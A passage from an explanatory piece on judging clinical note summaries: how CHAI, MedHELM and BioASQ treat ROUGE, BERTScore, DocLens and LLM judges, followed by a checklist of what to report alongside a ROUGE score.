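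CHAI recommends the PDQI-9, the PDSQI-9's predecessor, for collecting human feedback. It also recommends DocLens, which breaks the reference and the candidate into facts and compares them. DocLens can give credit for a fact that is worded differently from the reference, but it doesn't measure readability. Its completeness and conciseness scores depend on the reference, so it would miss an important fact that the physician had left out of the reference.

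*MedHELM* calculates ROUGE and BERTScore where references exist but treats them as secondary because of their "limited alignment with clinical judgment".

BioASQ still uses ROUGE. Its 2026 summarisation contest received 75 sets of summaries in many languages, and it would be hard to find clinicians to rate them all. Nentidis and colleagues use ROUGE to measure surface similarity, and that year they added an LLM judge to assess clinical quality. Their published table ranks the teams by BERTScore. In BioASQ's separate question-answering task, which had 280 new questions, experts score the written answers by hand, including for readability.

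CHAI gives a good reason not to use ROUGE to compare extractive summaries with abstractive ones. The reason is less convincing when two similar language models have very different ROUGE scores, because the gap can reveal a serious failure with little effort. BioASQ's approach suits a large contest that needs the same inexpensive score for every entry. A hospital usually has only a few systems to compare and has clinicians on its staff, so it has less reason to rely on ROUGE.

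### What to report beside a ROUGE score

- The software, its version and settings, with recall and precision as well as F1.
- Who wrote the references, and whether any system learned from similar ones.
- The score of a simple extractive baseline on the same notes.
- The average length, coverage and density of each system's summaries and of the references.
- A confidence interval for the gap between systems.
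- The number of missing, incorrect and unsupported facts.
- Clinicians' readability ratings, with the exact question, the number of raters and their agreement.
- For an LLM judge, the model and prompt, whether it saw the reference, and its agreement with clinicians on readability alone.
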